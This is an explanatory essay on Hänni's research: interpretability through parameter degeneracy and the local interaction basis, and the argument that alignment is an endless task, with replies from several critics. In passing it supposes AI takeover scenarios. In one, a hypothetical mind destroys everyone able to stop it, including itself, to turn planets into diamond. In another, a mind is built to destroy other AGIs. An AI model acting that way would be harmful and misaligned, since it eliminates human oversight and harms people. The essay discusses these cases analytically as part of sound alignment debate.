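The second source is a linear relation between gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. If raising one neuron's input and lowering another's by the same amount never affects the output, the weights into both can shift together, at least slightly. The third is a set of ReLU neurons that are active on the same inputs. The weights before and after them act as a single combined matrix, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

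Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures the total freedom by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, λ is half the number of parameters that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use 2λ as an effective parameter count, which is 2 for the matrix above.

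They made two changes to suit real networks. Their loss measures how far the outputs move from those of the original network, because two networks can have the same average error while doing different things. They also keep ε above zero, so that small differences count as noise. The result depends on ε, and they left open how to choose it. For example, if the loss for a single parameter w is 0.01w² + w⁴, the effective count is 1 when ε is far below 0.0001 but 1/2 when ε is far above it.

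They propose a change of basis, which describes each layer's activations in new coordinates. They first drop the directions in which the activations don't vary and rescale the rest to equal variance. In the example above, this leaves one coordinate instead of two. They then rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions that most affect the output, drop any that have no effect and scale the rest by their importance. The result, called the interaction basis, is essentially the same whichever linear coordinates the layer was originally written in. The derivation relies on the strong assumptions that activations and gradients are independent and that each layer can be treated separately.

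### The test on real networks

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests a version that needs less computation and uses effects on the next layer instead of the final output. Hänni helped refine the theory and first suggested the measure of how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. The paper compares the new basis with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the variation in the activations, not their effects.

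Across the middle layers of five small networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, PCA kept about 14 irrelevant directions and the new basis kept 3, but the features were no easier to interpret.

The clearest success was with small image classifiers. The new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer, and in one network 25 connections between each pair of layers kept nearly all of the accuracy. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction PCA spread over several directions. When the researchers corrected this direction using the true labels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they understood what the direction does.

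The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions without much harm, but PCA did nearly as well. TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, had sparser interactions in the new basis, but not by enough to help.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method failed because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. They had chosen this assumption as a simpler alternative to superposition. A change of basis can't give each of 10,000 features its own coordinate in a layer with 768 dimensions. The failure is consistent with superposition but only weak evidence for it, because the method's other assumptions could also be wrong.

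*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applied the idea of degeneracy in a way better suited to sparse computation. Its method looks for parts of the parameters that can be removed on some inputs without changing the output, even if they matter on others. This allows for a network that has many mechanisms but uses only a few at a time.

### How training gets there

Bushnaq and colleagues also cared about degeneracy because they took singular learning theory to show that training favours degenerate networks. They argued from this that training probably favours modular networks too, since the free parameters in one module stay free whatever happens in the others. But the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates these probabilities on the data. Such a learner favours large regions of good settings because they contain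 more of the probability. Real training starts from one random setting and improves it in small steps.

Hänni later argued that this makes them completely different learning algorithms. Whether training reaches a particular network depends on whether a path of small improvements leads there, and the shape of the loss around the end point is not a useful guide to whether such a path exists. If that shape does predict anything, it is probably because it also reveals something about the paths. Developers also stop training large language models before they reach a minimum of the loss.

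Hänni compared this to finding a definition in mathematics. A mathematician can look for a definition that makes certain theorems true, and may find one that nobody would have reached by gradually adjusting a worse one. Gradual adjustment also works poorly when a network has to learn the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1. Knowing any nine of the inputs doesn't help predict the product, so there is little to indicate which small adjustments would help. If the network is also rewarded for computing the product of the first two inputs, the first three and so on, learning each product makes the next easier to learn.

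Hänni was typically about 95% confident in these claims, but only within a way of thinking about networks that might soon be replaced. If the claims are right, they weaken the argument that training favours modular networks. They don't affect the algebra, since the matrix above has two free directions regardless of how training produced it. Hänni also doubted that learning theory could be made relevant to alignment, and had the same doubt about almost all existing alignment research.

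## The argument that alignment is an endless task

In *An Advent of Thought*, Hänni argues that people who hope to "solve" alignment have misjudged what kind of task it is. Hänni planned 24 notes, one for each day from 1 to 24 December 2024, but published only the first eight, on 17 March 2025. Hänni typically gave each claim a probability of at least 85%, but warned that the claims are largely likely to be right or wrong together and that all of them might be wrong.

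The argument has four steps:

1. Mathematics is an infinite endeavour. However much of it people do, most of what matters will remain to be done.
2. If mathematics is infinite, so is working out how to think.
3. A mind that keeps getting better at thinking will keep adopting new ways to think, and it can learn to handle these well only as they arrive.
4. So nobody can write down a method beforehand that will keep things going well as minds improve.

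### What makes an endeavour infinite

Hänni first defines an infinite endeavour as one where, after any finite amount of progress, more remains to be done than anyone has done so far. Proving a typical conjecture and coming up with special relativity are finite endeavours. Physics, writing novels, being funny and cooking mushroom pies are infinite.

Hänni then tests the definition on an example. Suppose you wake up every morning in a locked room with only a button in it, and you get one point for each day you press it. You can't make an art of button-pressing or even think about it much. There is always more pressing ahead of you than behind you, but Hänni doesn't want to call this infinite, because it offers almost nothing new. One fix is to count only "genuine novelty/challenge" as remaining work. Hänni wasn't quite happy with that and also suggested calling an endeavour infinite if no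 finite method for it does even moderately well. "Press the button every morning" is a finite method that does perfectly, so pressing the button isn't infinite by this definition.

Under the second repair, "infinite" means that no finite method does well, so the infinity of alignment can't be a reason to believe that no finite method will do. Hänni would need separate grounds for calling mathematics and alignment infinite in this stronger sense.

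Whether a task counts as endless also depends on how you weigh progress. Hänni treats an endeavour as a collection of pieces with different weights, and counts it as endless only if the total weight is infinite. Pieces that weigh 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never run out, but together they weigh 1, and the first ten make up 99.9% of that. A commenter called Ishual imagined a game with endless puzzles, each as novel as the last, where the points shrink the same way. Getting the maximum score would take forever, but a decent score takes only a few puzzles. So a task can still involve new challenges long after the stakes have become small. Hänni accepts that the choice of measure matters (someone who wants one particular theorem could reasonably see mathematics as finite) but leaves that question for later.

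Hänni thinks the later steps of the argument would still hold under a weaker claim, that 1,000 years of human research couldn't come close to finishing these endeavours.

### Mathematics, thinking and technology

Hänni claims that the theorems still unproved will always be worth more in total than those already proved, and that the same is true of mathematical objects and proof ideas. The main support is the impression one gets from looking at mathematics today or imagining how it looked in 1900. Hänni admits to being "far from content" with this justification. The history of mathematics makes the 1,000-year version of the claim plausible, but it is weak evidence that the claim holds forever.

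Hänni also raises the objection that the present state of the universe may have a finite description, and that running it forward would produce a great deal of mathematics, which seems to make it a finite method. Hänni replies that anything that got far would keep reinventing its own ways of thinking, so it wouldn't be a fixed protocol, though this notion "could use being made more precise". Much of the argument depends on this reply, but a program that rewrites its own methods still has a finite listing. Hänni therefore rules out only a method whose workings stay the same while it gets far.

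From mathematics, the argument goes round in a loop:

- **Mathematics to mathematical thinking.** A concept such as a vector space is something mathematicians study, but it is also something they think with. If there are endlessly many good concepts, there are endlessly many ways to improve at mathematics.
- **Mathematical thinking to thinking in general.** Mathematicians don't use some entirely different faculty when they work, so it would be strange if general thinking were infinitely easier to master.
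- **Thinking to technology.** Working out how to think means choosing which tools for thought to make and use, such as writing or probability, and these are technologies.
- **Technology to mathematics.** People invent mathematical objects to do things, and can use the real numbers without thinking about how to construct them, much as they use a laptop.

As Hänni says, the loop shows at most that the three endeavours are all infinite or all finite. Some links are also weaker than they look. An endeavour with an infinite part isn't always infinite itself. For example, if mathematics and one game of noughts and crosses each count for half of a combined endeavour, that endeavour is half finished once the game is over. Hänni excludes such cases by requiring the link to be "faithful", but defines the word mainly to make the rule true. The last link is mostly a resemblance. Still, the loop makes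 it harder to defend the view that thinking has a simple core, because anyone who holds it would have to explain why invention doesn't have one too.

Hänni's eleven-word summary of thinking is "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use". Finding them is itself an open-ended skill. In March 2025, the commenter Jonas Hallgren suggested that patterns might repeat from one level of thinking about thinking to the next. Hänni answered that each level again raises the problem of how to think about an infinitely rich subject. Hänni gave a probability of 0.93 that this is the right general picture of thinking, and would count it as right even if it held only for the next 10¹² years of thinking at the 2024 rate.

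### A finite way to learn

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hänni that there are endlessly many concepts to learn and strategies for learning them, but that the human genome builds a finite learning algorithm that finds both and seems to work. This algorithm may have no best version, since how quickly it should trust a pattern, for example, depends on the environment, but a wide range of versions would work. Nobody found the best settings for AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, and it still became radically superhuman. If perfect settings had cut its practice from 40 million games to 20 million, that would have saved about 12 hours.

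Hänni concedes that making an artificial newborn that thinks 100 times faster than a person is almost certainly a finite problem. But someone who knew the newborn's algorithm would still know little about how humanity comes to understand things, because people acquire many of their tools for learning after birth, most obviously language. Hänni compares the algorithm to the laws of physics, which eventually produce galaxies and living things, though someone who knows only the laws has not learned how. Speed also matters to intelligence, since nobody would call a program intelligent for eventually proving every provable theorem by checking every possible string of symbols.

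Byrnes is mostly talking about what it takes to build a capable mind, and Hänni about what it takes to understand one, so both could be right. The difficulty of alignment depends on how much of a mind its makers have to understand. AlphaZero's designers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that it would play to win. If designers could settle the goals of a more general AI in the same way, they might not need to understand its thinking.

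Hänni doesn't believe that values can be settled like this. In a later comment, posted as Kaarel, Hänni describes a person's values as the product of continuing ethical thought, rather than a hidden list that exists before it. Notes 9 to 18 were meant to argue for this view, and notes 19 to 24 were meant to cover futures in which humanity itself keeps growing smarter. Neither set had been published by March 2025. Hänni's 2026 repository has notes on both subjects, but not as the planned sequence.

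### The AI proofs of 2026

Hänni's 2025 remark that no language model had yet proved an interesting conjecture is now out of date. According to Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), AI systems were producing proofs by July 2026 and had solved a few problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes a profound change in the experience of doing mathematics. The remark wasn't a premise of the essay, in which Hänni already expected AI to overtake humanity this century by default.

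The new systems are a better test of another claim, that nobody will build a system that is both impressive at mathematics and well understood by its makers. The program that checks every string is easy to understand, but it wouldn't solve any interesting open problem even with a computer the size of the galaxy. A system that makes real progress in mathematics has to find new concepts and think with them, so knowing its original design isn't enough to understand it.

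This has held up so far. Developers know their networks' architecture and how they trained them, but interpretability research is far from explaining how a network arrives at a hard proof. Mathematicians can study the proof itself without understanding the thinking that produced it, as they can with a colleague's paper.

It isn't a severe test, though, because the leading systems are trained networks that nobody designed to be transparent. Their success is little evidence of whether a transparent system could match them. Asked whether any set of ideas could give an understandable system that proves Fermat's Last Theorem with less computation than fits in the galaxy, Hänni thought that "maybe" none could, and that finding one would at least be very difficult. Byrnes could also cite today's leading systems as evidence for his view, since a finite training procedure produced them. Hänni guesses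 that current models still owe more of their understanding to humans than to their own discoveries, though by a smaller ratio than that of Mount Everest to an elephant.

The same disagreement arises in interpretability. In *kh's shortform*, Hänni, posting as kh in 2026, criticised the assumption that a network has a fixed list of variables for researchers to find, such as the features from sparse autoencoders. Hänni argued that a system that solves many kinds of hard problems should be able to choose which smaller questions to work on as it goes. Similarly, a memory cell in a general-purpose computer can mean something different in every program. One researcher replied that they were trying to understand the computer first and would leave the programs for later. This defence is reasonable, and it is strongest if Byrnes is right that the underlying machinery explains most of what matters.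 If Hänni is right, interpretability researchers need better philosophical ideas about how thinking is structured before they can know what to look for. Hänni allowed that a single pass through a language model may be too simple for the criticism to apply.

### Why a plan made in advance is not enough

The seventh note, *alignment is infinite*, applies all this to what Hänni calls the big alignment problem, which is to make things go well while minds keep getting better at thinking, forever. The problem is hard because by the time people can see a new way of thinking clearly enough to analyse it, they are often already using it or about to. They also often can't understand it well without trying it out.

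Hänni finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 identifying the internet as something to manage, let alone understanding it well enough to do so. Nobody could have worked out much about the axiomatic method before someone developed it, and people didn't learn some of the most important things about it until Gödel, two thousand years later. People without language could hardly have prepared for language. Hänni concludes that minds will have to meet an endless series of new challenges with whatever understanding they have at the time.

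These examples are good evidence that understanding comes late, but weaker evidence that this is dangerous, because humanity survived the arrival of language and the axiomatic method without preparing for either. Ishual's point about measures applies here, since securing the future may only require handling the few changes that could ruin everything. That might be a finite task even if understanding every change is not. Hänni could answer that nobody knows beforehand which changes are that dangerous.

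Hänni argues that a finite method for doing the thinking itself would amount to a finite method for doing mathematics or science, so it fails for the same reasons. General methods are still useful, as they are in mathematics, but they don't complete the task.

Another objection is that some minds may not want to improve forever. A mind that only wants to turn most of the planets in the galaxy into diamond could launch simple probes to do this, destroy everyone able to stop them, including itself, and never think about alignment again. Hänni grants that alignment wouldn't be infinite for such a mind, but considers its values very strange. A mind with almost any values has problems to solve, and humanity already cares about some intellectual projects for their own sake. But a society with less strange values could also stop, if it decided that it was clever enough and that further growth wasn't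 worth the risk. Hänni allows for restraint in the pace of growth but expects that our values will keep leading us to want more growth. This view again depends on the missing notes.

### Small problems and useful textbooks

Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets an achievable target. You have solved the problem if you have avoided a bad AI takeover, built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence and become able to get a significant portion of those benefits from some of the agents. Hänni's big problem would remain even then, because those agents, or the people using them, would keep developing new ways of thinking.

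Hänni does call two small alignment problems "quite solvable". One is to create a system smarter than humanity that is fine to create. Humanity next year will be such a system, and so, probably, would people genetically modified to be somewhat smarter than anyone alive, or some kinds of mind upload (a person's mind running on a computer). None of the three shows how an AI company could make its next model safe. The other problem is to end the present period of high risk from AI. Hänni's solution is to convince humanity that building a non-human system smarter than itself would be a very bad idea, and to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI).

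To show where the difficulty lies, Hänni asks what a text from outside could help us do.

| What the text would let us do | Hänni's answer |
|---|---|
| End the period of acute AI risk | Probably possible in 100,000 words. It could make a compelling case for caution or explain how to upload minds. |
| Make an AI that ends this period | More or less, since uploaded people might think better and choose to be careful. |
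| Make a much more alien mind that is smarter than us and good to make | More or less. It could write another book and then destroy itself. |
| Make an alien mind that does big things in the world directly | Probably. The text could be source code for a mind that does nothing but destroy AGIs for a century, then destroys itself. |
| Understand how to build such a mind ourselves, from a real textbook | Much harder, but probably possible. Hänni has no constructive argument and doubts that we should ever try a plan of our own like this. |
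| Make an alien guardian that stays ahead of humanity indefinitely | Harder still, and likely never a good idea. The guardian would have to continue alignment research itself. |

Hänni admits that several of these answers satisfy the question's wording but not its intent. They also show only that a suitable text exists. A generator choosing words at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given text of that length with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Hänni tentatively estimates that people who tried to write one of the texts that would end the period of risk would have a more than 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. That is only a lower bound, but such a low figure fits poorly with the description "quite solvable".

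### What alignment researchers should do

Hänni knows of no research that makes meaningful progress on creating an AI that is smarter than us and good to make. Hänni most wanted to persuade researchers in agent foundations, who are trying to find a mathematical theory of what minds and agents are. Hänni likes them more than almost any others in alignment and is drawn to their approach, but calls it a contemporary form of alchemy when it aims at one final "aligned artifact". Hänni compares treating a real mind as an approximation to some ideal, uncomputable reasoner to treating a theorem as an approximation to a grand formula for all of mathematics. Hänni advises them to be more ambitious and to think more broadly about how thinking works. Some results can still be more important than others even if the subject is endless.

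Hänni has remarked that most proposals for alignment come down to "make a guy that solves alignment for you". If the essay is right, no AI could solve alignment for good, but AIs could still keep handling each new challenge as it came. Hänni concedes in a footnote that the published notes don't rule this out. Hänni expects such a future to contain AIs doing AI things and almost nothing meaningfully human.

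The most important gap in the argument is that developers who accepted every step of it could still aim for a first generation of AIs that cares about people and does the endless work well. This might be extremely hard, because developers would have to give the AIs the right values and keep those values intact as the AIs grew. The endlessness of mathematics doesn't show whether that is possible.

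### A ban, and smarter people

In a 2025 comment, Hänni gave a probability above 0.98 that the future will be profoundly non-human, in a bad sense, if anyone creates smarter-than-human AI this century, leaving aside AIs that are more or less synthetic humans. Hänni has also called for a ban on AGI and guessed, without having thought about it much, that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, does more good than harm.

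For at least the next 100 years, Hänni would rather increase human abilities through biology, culture and education. Beren Millidge disagrees, arguing that enhanced humans would pose a deeper alignment problem than AI does, and that the only possible advantage of this path is that it would start later. The endlessness argument can't settle the disagreement, because people who keep getting smarter also run into ways of thinking that nobody has prepared for. Hänni relies instead on continuity, arguing that improving an existing mind generally has many good properties that making a new one from scratch lacks. In replying to Millidge, Hänni lists only the advantages of the human path, without weighing them against those of AGI, and admits that both paths could be bad. A commenter worried about a split between a very smart group and everyone else, or about psychopaths gaining control, and Hänni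 agreed that these were problems to deal with.

Hänni doubts that there is a formula for becoming smarter safely but has sketched some precautions. An uploaded person could change small parts one at a time and keep an earlier version that can examine each change and undo it. Before making many copies and sharing power with them, the upload should think about what goes wrong in democracies. Hänni would also choose people who have kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. Kindness alone might not last, because a growing mind could come to care more about the new beings it could create than about the people who already exist.
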